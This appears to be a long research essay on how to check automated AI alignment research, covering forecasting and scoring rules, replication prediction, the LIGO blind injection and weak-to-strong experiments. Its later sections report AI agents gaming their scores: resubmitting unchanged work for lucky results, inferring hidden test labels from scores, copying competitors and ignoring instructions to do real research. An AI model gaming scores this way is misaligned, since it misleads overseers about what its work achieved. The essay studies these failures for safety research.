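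A model could do the task well and still write a poor summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly, but its best summary helped the weaker model only about as much as 15 examples would. When the experimenters scrambled the word order in some of the examples, Claude Opus often declined to state a rule, while Sonnet kept stating one even when half of the examples were wrong.

However, the scrambling was random, so the bad examples conflicted and a careful summariser could notice. If the same mistake had appeared in all 100 examples, a perfect summariser would have confidently stated the wrong rule. Compactification has the same weakness, because its score rewards predicting the papers' conclusions, whether or not they are right. But it could make a shared assumption easier to spot. Someone who reads ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model may count them as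 ten pieces of evidence. If an agent compressed them into one paper, the reader would see a single argument and could ask what it assumes.

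## Prediction: committing to results before they are known

A summary or theory can fit every past result and still be wrong about the next. Scientists often test for this by predicting results that nobody has yet seen. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of several undiscovered elements. He expected one of them to have an atomic weight of about 68 and to be 5.9 times as dense as water. Four years later a French chemist discovered this element, gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7, and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer sample had a density of 5.9.

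The periodic table already fitted the sixty or so elements that chemists knew. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a few successful predictions should be stronger evidence than all those fits.

### Whether a prediction counts for more

Whewell thought that a theory deserves more credit for predicting new facts than for explaining facts its author already knew. Mill answered that successful predictions impress the uninformed, but that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was found before or after the theory. Bayes' rule seems to support Mill's view. Under the rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable it is if the theory is true compared with how probable it is otherwise, regardless of when it was observed.

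John Worrall, a philosopher of science, thinks that how strongly data support a theory depends on whether the scientist used them to build it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain, by an amount they later put at 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. In 1915 Einstein derived this figure from general relativity, which had nothing he could adjust to make it come out right. By Worrall's standard, this old fact supports relativity as strongly as a new one would. The naturalist Philip Gosse, by contrast, proposed in 1857 that God had created the rocks with fossils already in them. His theory fits any fossil because he built the fossils into it.

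A scientist still learns something from data she has used. Young calculated the wavelength of light from thin films, which showed him which version of the wave theory to use but gave him little reason to believe the theory itself. The fringes around shadows gave a matching wavelength, which did support the theory.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a statistical reason for preferring predictions in 2004. Data contain random errors as well as a real pattern, and a theory that follows the errors too closely will predict badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hirotugu Akaike had shown in the 1970s that, under fairly general conditions, one can estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data by

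log L − k,

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the existing data and k is the number of adjustable quantities in it. Suppose that ten measurements lie on a straight line apart from random errors of a known size. A line has two adjustable quantities, and on average its log L will be 4 below that of a perfect fit. A curve with ten adjustable quantities can pass through every point. Measured from the perfect fit, the line scores −4 − 2 = −6 and the curve scores 0 − 10 = −10, so the line should predict better although it fits worse.

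Someone who has seen all ten points might overfit them by choosing the curve. Someone who saw only five and correctly predicted the rest probably didn't overfit, so her success suggests she chose her theory well. But readers who can see both models and count the adjustable quantities can check for overfitting directly, without the prediction. The theory based on all ten points may even be the better one, because it draws on more data.

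This claim is weaker than Whewell's but still makes prediction useful in an automated lab. An AI agent could try two hundred explanations of a result in an afternoon and report only the neatest. A reader can't allow for the other 199 without the lab's logs, but doesn't need to if the agent registered its prediction beforehand. A lab could also apply Worrall's test literally, by giving a fresh copy of the agent everything except the result and seeing whether it reaches the same theory. This works only if the result wasn't in the model's training data, which is also the main thing to check when testing AI forecasting.

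### Scoring a forecast

A prediction like "this method will probably work" is hard to mark right or wrong, so forecasters give probabilities. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a researcher believes that an experiment will succeed with probability q, but states p. Her expected score is

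q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q, so she does best by stating what she believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The absolute error, |p − o|, rewards exaggeration, though it looks just as reasonable. Here are the expected penalties for someone who believes the probability is 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
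|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The choice between proper scoring rules matters too, especially for safety assessments, which deal in small probabilities. If the real risk is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected Brier score only about 1% worse than one who says 1%. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, the same understatement makes the expected score about 65% worse.

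A good score requires both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to tell the cases that will succeed from those that won't. Suppose that half of a hundred findings will replicate. Ann gives every finding a 50% chance. Bob gives 90% to fifty findings, of which 35 replicate, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 15 replicate. Both of them score 0.25. Ann is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one finding from another. Bob can tell them apart fairly well but is overconfident, and he would have scored 0.21 if he had said 70% and 30%. Statisticians separate the two skills by writing the score as

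Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration,

which is 0.25 − 0 + 0 for Ann and 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.04 for Bob. Bob is the more useful of the two, because somebody who knows his record can correct his overconfidence, at least while the questions stay similar.

### How well people predict research

Several of the large replication projects asked other researchers to bet on the results before anyone had seen them. Traders could buy a contract that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 meant roughly that traders gave the finding a 70% chance of replicating. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, with 103 findings. If a price of at least 0.50 counts as predicting replication, market prices predicted 76 of the results correctly, or 73%. A survey of the same people predicted 66% correctly.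 Giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time, since 51 of the findings replicated. The traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63.

The SCORE programme, whose replications were described earlier, had similar results. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 37 replications, and groups that discussed each claim by a fixed procedure correctly predicted 68%.

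Researchers clearly know something about which findings will hold up, but much of what they know may be visible in the original statistics. In a project on COVID-19 preprints, one team set the opening market prices by a simple rule based on the original p-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices classified 76% of the replicated claims correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices after trading. The difference may be chance, but trading doesn't seem to have added much.

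New experiments may be harder to predict than repeats, because forecasters have no earlier result to start from. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a market on 22 hypotheses that researchers were about to test with new experimental designs. Neither the 39 traders nor a survey predicted the results well. Forecasts were much more accurate in a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, who paid thousands of online workers to press two keys alternately under different incentives. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work under 15 of the incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual experts. Citations, academic rank and field made no difference to accuracy. Non-experts made larger errors but were about as good as the experts at ranking the incentives.

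DellaVigna later helped to run a website where researchers collect forecasts of their studies before they have the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the site's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts and included 66 with results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A developer would therefore do better to average many researchers' forecasts of an alignment experiment than to ask the most senior or most confident person on the team.

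Early automated methods were bad at predicting replication. Three AI systems in SCORE learned to predict how human experts would rate claims. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the systems matched the spread of the experts' judgements modestly well but couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. This is a small example of Bowkis and colleagues' worry about training on human approval, although the experts' ratings did contain useful information.

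A later competition gave teams the outcomes of past replications to learn from. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of 10 teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the second round, 78% of the claims that the systems rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the systems still discriminated fairly well (61% against 29%), but their calibration got worse. The third-round claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and only 46% replicated, compared with 52% and 55% in the rounds the teams had learned from. There were only 41 claims, so some of the decline may be noise. But an automated lab should expect its forecasts to become less well calibrated whenever it moves to a new kind of experiment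 or a new model, which is when it would most want to rely on them.

### How well language models predict research

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best people at forecasting world events over a few months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August, set by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems also took the first two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

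Models can also predict the results of some experiments on people. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 simulated the respondents' answers, and the differences between those answers predicted the real effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The predictions stayed accurate for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so leaked results can't explain them. However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects.

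The results of AI experiments are closer to what an automated alignment researcher would need to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 with access to earlier papers got 51.9% right. After they trained it on 6,000 past pairs, it got 77% right on 1,585 new ones.

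The untrained model probably knew a little and also had a bias towards one position. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and Wen and colleagues counted its answer as wrong unless it was the same both times. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule.

For a human baseline, 25 researchers judged 45 of the harder pairs in language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best researcher on each topic after seeing the answers raises the human figure to 27 pairs. These results are decent evidence that the task is hard for experts, but weak evidence of how much better the system was.

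Wen and colleagues took several steps to keep the answers from leaking. At least one idea in every test pair came out after the base model's training cutoff, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. When they added the names of famous labs to the losing ideas, accuracy hardly changed. The system also correctly judged 21 of 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. This is the cleanest test, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

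Newer models do better without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and run 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning tasks. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. Because the experiments were new, no model could have read the results. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual score changes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea it ranked highest would yield about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. The direction was probably easier to guess than in ordinary research, because the proposing models had to try to make the score worse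 half the time.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. For Opus, each unit of real change corresponded to a predicted change of about 0.61 on average. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would underestimate large changes, because it can't know in advance which ideas will have unusually large effects. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with Opus's R² of 0.49 would predict only 0.49 per unit of real change. In the other direction, each unit of change that Opus predicted corresponded to a real change of about 0.49/0.61, or 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. The same calculation gives 0.6 to 0.7 for the other four models.

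Some results are too noisy for anyone to predict exactly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on four AI research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same run. Predicting the previous score each time gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. They reran 24 of the experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it around 2030. Both this test and the one by Bansal and colleagues covered only models, so it's unclear how human researchers would compare.

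The skill also varies by training stage. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether a model could pick which of several training runs to continue when they were a fifth of the way through. In pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of text, GPT-5.6 Sol's picks ended close to the best result and needed 34–43% less computing than continuing the runs then in the lead. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its forecasts were no better than continuing the leaders. Most alignment training happens in those two later stages.

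Predicting where science will go next may be harder still. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 recent advances into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models they tested, picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. But it also did no better than chance on advances from before its training cutoff, which it could have read about. So the yes-or-no questions may partly measure something other than foresight, such as whether a model notices small changes to a claim.

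### From short-run accuracy to long-run judgement

A safety assessment needs judgements about systems and situations that don't exist yet. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether people or models that forecast well over a few months are also more reliable at making these judgements. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast both near-term events and the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. Some were experts on a particular risk, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions that resolve within about two years.

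Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the long run. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall and both badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

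| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but that doesn't show they were right to worry more about AI. Someone who expects rapid change everywhere will do well on questions about AI benchmarks, whatever she knows about whether capable AI is dangerous. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters'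 was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps much in predicting whether something unprecedented will happen.

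Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of any long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants leaned neither worried nor unworried, so a participant's short-run record gave no help in choosing between 1% and 6%. Forecasting skill may still be useful over the long run. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and few of them were about AI, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Good forecasters could also differ about the risk and still be closer to the truth on average, which nobody can check yet.

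Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that one reason for the stalemate may be that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come late.

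Estimates of long-run probabilities may also depend heavily on the wording of the question. A reader of the tournament's report noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less affected, but nobody had tested them. Hardly anyone gets feedback on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, whereas rain forecasters get regular practice at distinguishing 10% from 30%.

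More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030. In a follow-up study, the institute looked for near-term questions whose answers would change the two sides' minds about AI.

An automated researcher would raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent has predicted the results of thousands of experiments with excellent calibration, and now gives a new model a 1% chance of scheming. Its record is some evidence of good judgement, but predicting whether a model will scheme is a different kind of question. A record on that kind of question would also build up slowly. If the agent gave ten successive models a 1% chance and none of them schemed, that result would be 90% likely if the real risk were 1% each time, and 60% likely if it were 5%. It would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.5, even if people could tell for certain which models had schemed.

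### Using prediction to train and check automated researchers

Prediction is a very attractive training signal for questions that experiments can answer. A lab that runs thousands of experiments gets the correct answers without extra work, and an agent can't improve its score by writing more persuasively. Bowkis and colleagues mention prediction as a possible way to improve judgement on fuzzy tasks, since a model that learned to predict the results of alignment experiments might also become better at predicting whether a model will scheme in deployment.

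The rise in accuracy from 51.9% to 77% in the experiment by Wen and colleagues is encouraging, because it shows that a model can learn a form of research judgement from past outcomes. But when they trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it was right only 48% of the time, so their best predictor gave no reasons for its answers. That is fine for choosing which of fifty experiments to run first, but much less useful in a safety assessment, where people need to know what a conclusion depends on. This trade-off between accuracy and explanation may be weakening, since Bansal and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models they tested.

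An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts can score well by choosing experiments with obvious results, so the reward should depend on how far it beats a simple baseline forecast, such as the previous score. A different agent should run the experiment, because whoever writes the code makes many small choices that could push the result towards the forecast.

Prediction could also improve research without any training. In one version of Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It often wrote down numerical predictions and stated in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. It reached the same scores with 1.38 times less compute, but the error range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. It also searched the literature much more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

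Forecasts can also help human reviewers decide which results to check. If a lab collected forecasts from its researchers and from several different models before each experiment, reviewers could see which results nearly all the forecasts got wrong. Those results are either the most informative or the most likely to come from a bug, so either way they deserve an early replication. The method would miss an error that all the forecasters shared, because the wrong result would match their forecasts.

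### Whether predicting a test shows what it measures

Bowkis and colleagues make the more basic objection that training an agent to predict test results is no better than the tests themselves. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent learns how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, it could predict every result without learning anything about honesty.

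This is correct for an agent that only predicts the tests it trained on. Suppose a model passes an honesty test because it recognises the test. An agent that predicted a pass will be right whether it believes the model is honest or just good at spotting tests. If both explanations give a 95% chance of passing, another pass doesn't favour either.

A prediction is informative when rival explanations imply different results. For example, researchers could remove the clues that reveal to a model that it is being tested. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of passing the new version if it is honest, but only a 20% chance if it had been relying on the clues. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The team also learns about the original test, because a failure would have shown that its results were misleading. Thinking of the rival explanation is the hard part, and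 an agent with a high forecasting score may still fail to do it.

Researchers can also check whether a test predicts behavior outside the test. Psychologists have validated personality tests this way since the 1950s. A test of conscientiousness should predict who turns up to work on time, and if it doesn't, they have reason to doubt that it measures conscientiousness. Likewise, a model's score on an honesty test should predict whether it admits that its experiment failed or reports a mistake that no user has noticed. A lab could register these predictions before releasing its models and compare them with how the models behave in ordinary use. If high-scoring models were no more honest than low-scoring ones, the lab would know to stop relying on the test.

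This answers the objection only for dishonesty that people can eventually observe. If a model behaved dishonestly only in situations that no lab had created and no user had met, both its test results and the behaviour researchers used to validate the test would look honest. The predictions would all come true, so the lab could not tell from them that the test had missed the dishonesty.

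## Testing a method on cases with known answers

A lab can find out what a test misses by trying it on a case with a known answer. For example, it could train a model to lie about one subject and see whether its honesty test catches the lie. Scientists check instruments similarly, and people who combine experts' judgements often score the experts first on questions with known answers. These checks all rely on the assumption that the known case resembles the unknown one. Physicists argued about this assumption in the 1970s while trying to decide whether anyone had detected gravitational waves.

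### The experimenter's regress

General relativity predicts that violent events, such as collisions between stars, produce faint ripples in space called gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which a passing wave should set vibrating. He reported about seven signals a day, according to Feiten's notes, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) puts this at about a thousand times the rate the theory implied. Six other experiments detected no gravitational waves.

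The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they were caught in a circle he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector finds gravitational waves if there are any, but physicists needed a good detector to learn whether there were any. So they could not tell from the results alone whether Weber's detector was faulty or the other six were. Collins found that, to decide which results to believe, physicists also considered things like an experimenter's reputation, the size of his university and even his nationality.

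Calibration seems to offer a way to check a method when its results can't be verified directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of testing a new spectrometer by seeing whether it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. Nobody could make a suitable gravitational wave on demand, so Weber's critics instead sent pulses of known energy into their bar detectors. The entry reports that the critics detected these pulses, but Weber's method of analysis did not.

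Collins replied that calibration works only if the surrogate affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real thing. A pulse at one end of a bar is different from a wave that acts on the whole bar, so Weber could have rejected the test. He did something similar when he admitted that his critics' analysis was better at finding short pulses but concluded that the real waves must be longer.

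Franklin thinks the physicists still had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, and he seems to be right. The critics looked for longer pulses too, and they found nothing when they tried Weber's analysis on their own data. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings turned out to be four hours apart. His method therefore failed an accidental test with a known answer, because one wave can't take four hours to travel between two detectors on Earth.

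But Collins was right that calibration alone can't show that the surrogate is a good one. The physicists could defend theirs because they could use general relativity to predict roughly what a gravitational wave would do to a bar detector. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a scheming model would behave in a test.

### LIGO's secret fake

The teams running the next generation of detectors tested their own scientists as well as their instruments. The LIGO team, with two detectors in the United States, and the Virgo team, with one in Italy, agreed that a few members could secretly add false signals to the data, or add none. On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty saw a signal that looked like two very dense objects spiralling into each other. After months of analysis, the teams estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote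 a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. According to LIGO, they then opened a sealed envelope in front of about 300 colleagues and learned that the signal was fake.

The secrecy made this a much better test than an announced drill. The test covered the whole process, including the decision to publish. In a talk at LIGO (2017), one of the scientists said that the possibility of a fake gave everyone a reason to doubt whatever they had believed beforehand.

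The fake signal itself contained mistakes. The analysts had concluded that it came from two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. The signal's creators had used an outdated model of the wave and got a sign wrong for one detector. Planted answers used to mark AI agents are likely to include some errors too.

LIGO warned afterwards that the first real signal might look nothing like the fake one planted as a test. The real signal, which arrived in September 2015, came from two merging black holes, so the practice had been realistic. A developer could run a similar exercise by secretly including a model with a known flaw among those its reviewers assess, then checking whether the final safety assessment reports the flaw.

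### When success on a proxy carries over

Developers face the same difficulty when they train an agent on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues use "true task" for the job developers want the agent to do and "training proxy" for the easier job they train it on. For instance, an agent might practise finding planted mistakes in research papers (the proxy) so that it can later find unknown mistakes in a safety assessment (the true task).

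For this to work, three things must hold:

- Agents that do well on the proxy also do well on the true task.
- This link survives the move from training to real use.
- The agent's performance survives the move too.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two, because developers can keep training an agent on data from its actual work. That training should help the agent keep its skill, but it is less clear that it would keep performance on planted mistakes linked to performance on real ones. The agent could keep improving on planted mistakes while the mistakes in real research changed.

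The first condition leads back to Collins's circle. Developers need to measure performance on the true task to find out whether the proxy is good, but they are using a proxy because they can't measure that. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict when a skill will carry over, or find better ways to judge the true task. Both will take experiments, and Bowkis and colleagues want most of these to use tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers.

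### Training a strong model with a weak one

Weak-to-strong supervision is another test with known answers. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for human supervisors. Some of these labels are wrong, but the researchers hold back the correct ones and use them to measure how much the strong model learned.

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model answers 80% correctly when trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it has gained 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the performance gap recovered is 0.75.

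In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had searched for better training methods. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

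The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112, so some of the agents' advantage came from working longer. But their work cost only $22 an hour. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum, and they did much better when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without the suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it made them run full experiments before they had used small tests to check whether an idea made sense.

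Most of their methods were understandable. One, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong about each example and combines this estimate with the strong model's guess to produce a better label. It trains the strong model on the improved labels, then uses the trained model to improve the labels again.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and chose that answer. On a coding task where the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

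Some agents worked out the hidden labels from their scores. With 1,000 test questions and the percentages above, the gap between the two models is 200 questions, so each additional correct answer raises the score by 1/200, or 0.005. An agent can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the new score which answer was right. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as tight as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

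Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacks, but 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect let them use the test set to choose between methods. In an extreme case, one agent tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next.

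The best method transferred fairly well to new subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code, because it relied on the model's first guesses, which were poor on that subject.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one that had scored 0.78. We therefore can't tell from this trial how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the large model's own guesses was too simple. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

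It's also unclear how well a weak model stands in for a person. Collin Burns and colleagues, who introduced this setup at OpenAI in 2023, pointed out that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say because they learn from so much human writing. Such a model might copy its human supervisors' mistakes more readily than today's strong models copy a weak model's. A method could then recover nearly the whole gap in the experiment but much less of it when people are the supervisors.

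### Ten known failures

A second experiment, published in August 2026, was closer to the everyday work of fixing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten bad behaviours, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

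Each benchmark score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. The experimenters combined these scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. The experimenters also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

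The agents' methods then faced several tests that the agents had not optimised:

- On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- In open-ended audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This is good evidence for testing a method on several different cases with known answers. Epidemiologists similarly recommend combining methods that have different biases.

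The comparison with people is weaker evidence because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities, which suggests that the task is hard to get right in one attempt.

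The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the best would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it really was, so the paper doesn't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This supports Leike's view that many cheap attempts can make up for weaker research taste, at least when scoring can separate good attempts from bad ones.

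Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor could have missed subtler cases.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

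Researchers can already recognise all ten failures and have built tests for them. The paper notes that agents would have nothing to optimise for a new or very rare failure. Some failures may also appear only after days of independent work, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can fix known problems in small models, but weak evidence about a problem like scheming, for which nobody has a test they fully trust.

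### When the score is the wrong target

Arcadia Impact, an organisation that does AI safety research, has studied what agents do during such runs. Its alignment team gave groups of four to six Claude agents a research task, a leaderboard and a hidden test that scored each submission. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Partway through, the team copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. A second model then judged how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

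In one run, the agents had to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts, and the score rose steadily. The researcher thought it had gone well, but had missed two tricks that came out in the interviews. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates to get a lucky score. These tricks didn't spoil the overall result.

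In a second run, the agents had to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and make it survive further training. Their first solutions already got the top score, so the test could no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. The agents then invented harder tests, and the team considers this by far its most successful run. When the team repeated it, the agents did much the same. However, their descriptions of their work became so hard to follow that the team struggled to check the work.

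The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. A language model scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had realised that the scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text until it got a high one. The team asked them to do proper research instead, but they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. One agent started collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

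Three runs are too few to show how common this is. The interviews also depend on agents describing themselves honestly, and asking an agent about its goals may change what it does next. But the interviews fit the April experiment, where agents also exploited random variation in the scores. Telling agents the real goal may not be enough to prevent this. One reader of the case studies had told Claude that only a final, unseen test mattered, and Claude still used its last 13 submissions to try different random starting points on the test it could see.

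A lab could remove the incentive by scoring only the final method, once, on fresh data. This works for the first two tasks but not for the blog post, because a fresh judgement by the same model would have the same biases, and there is no set of correct answers to use instead.

### Planting flaws in models

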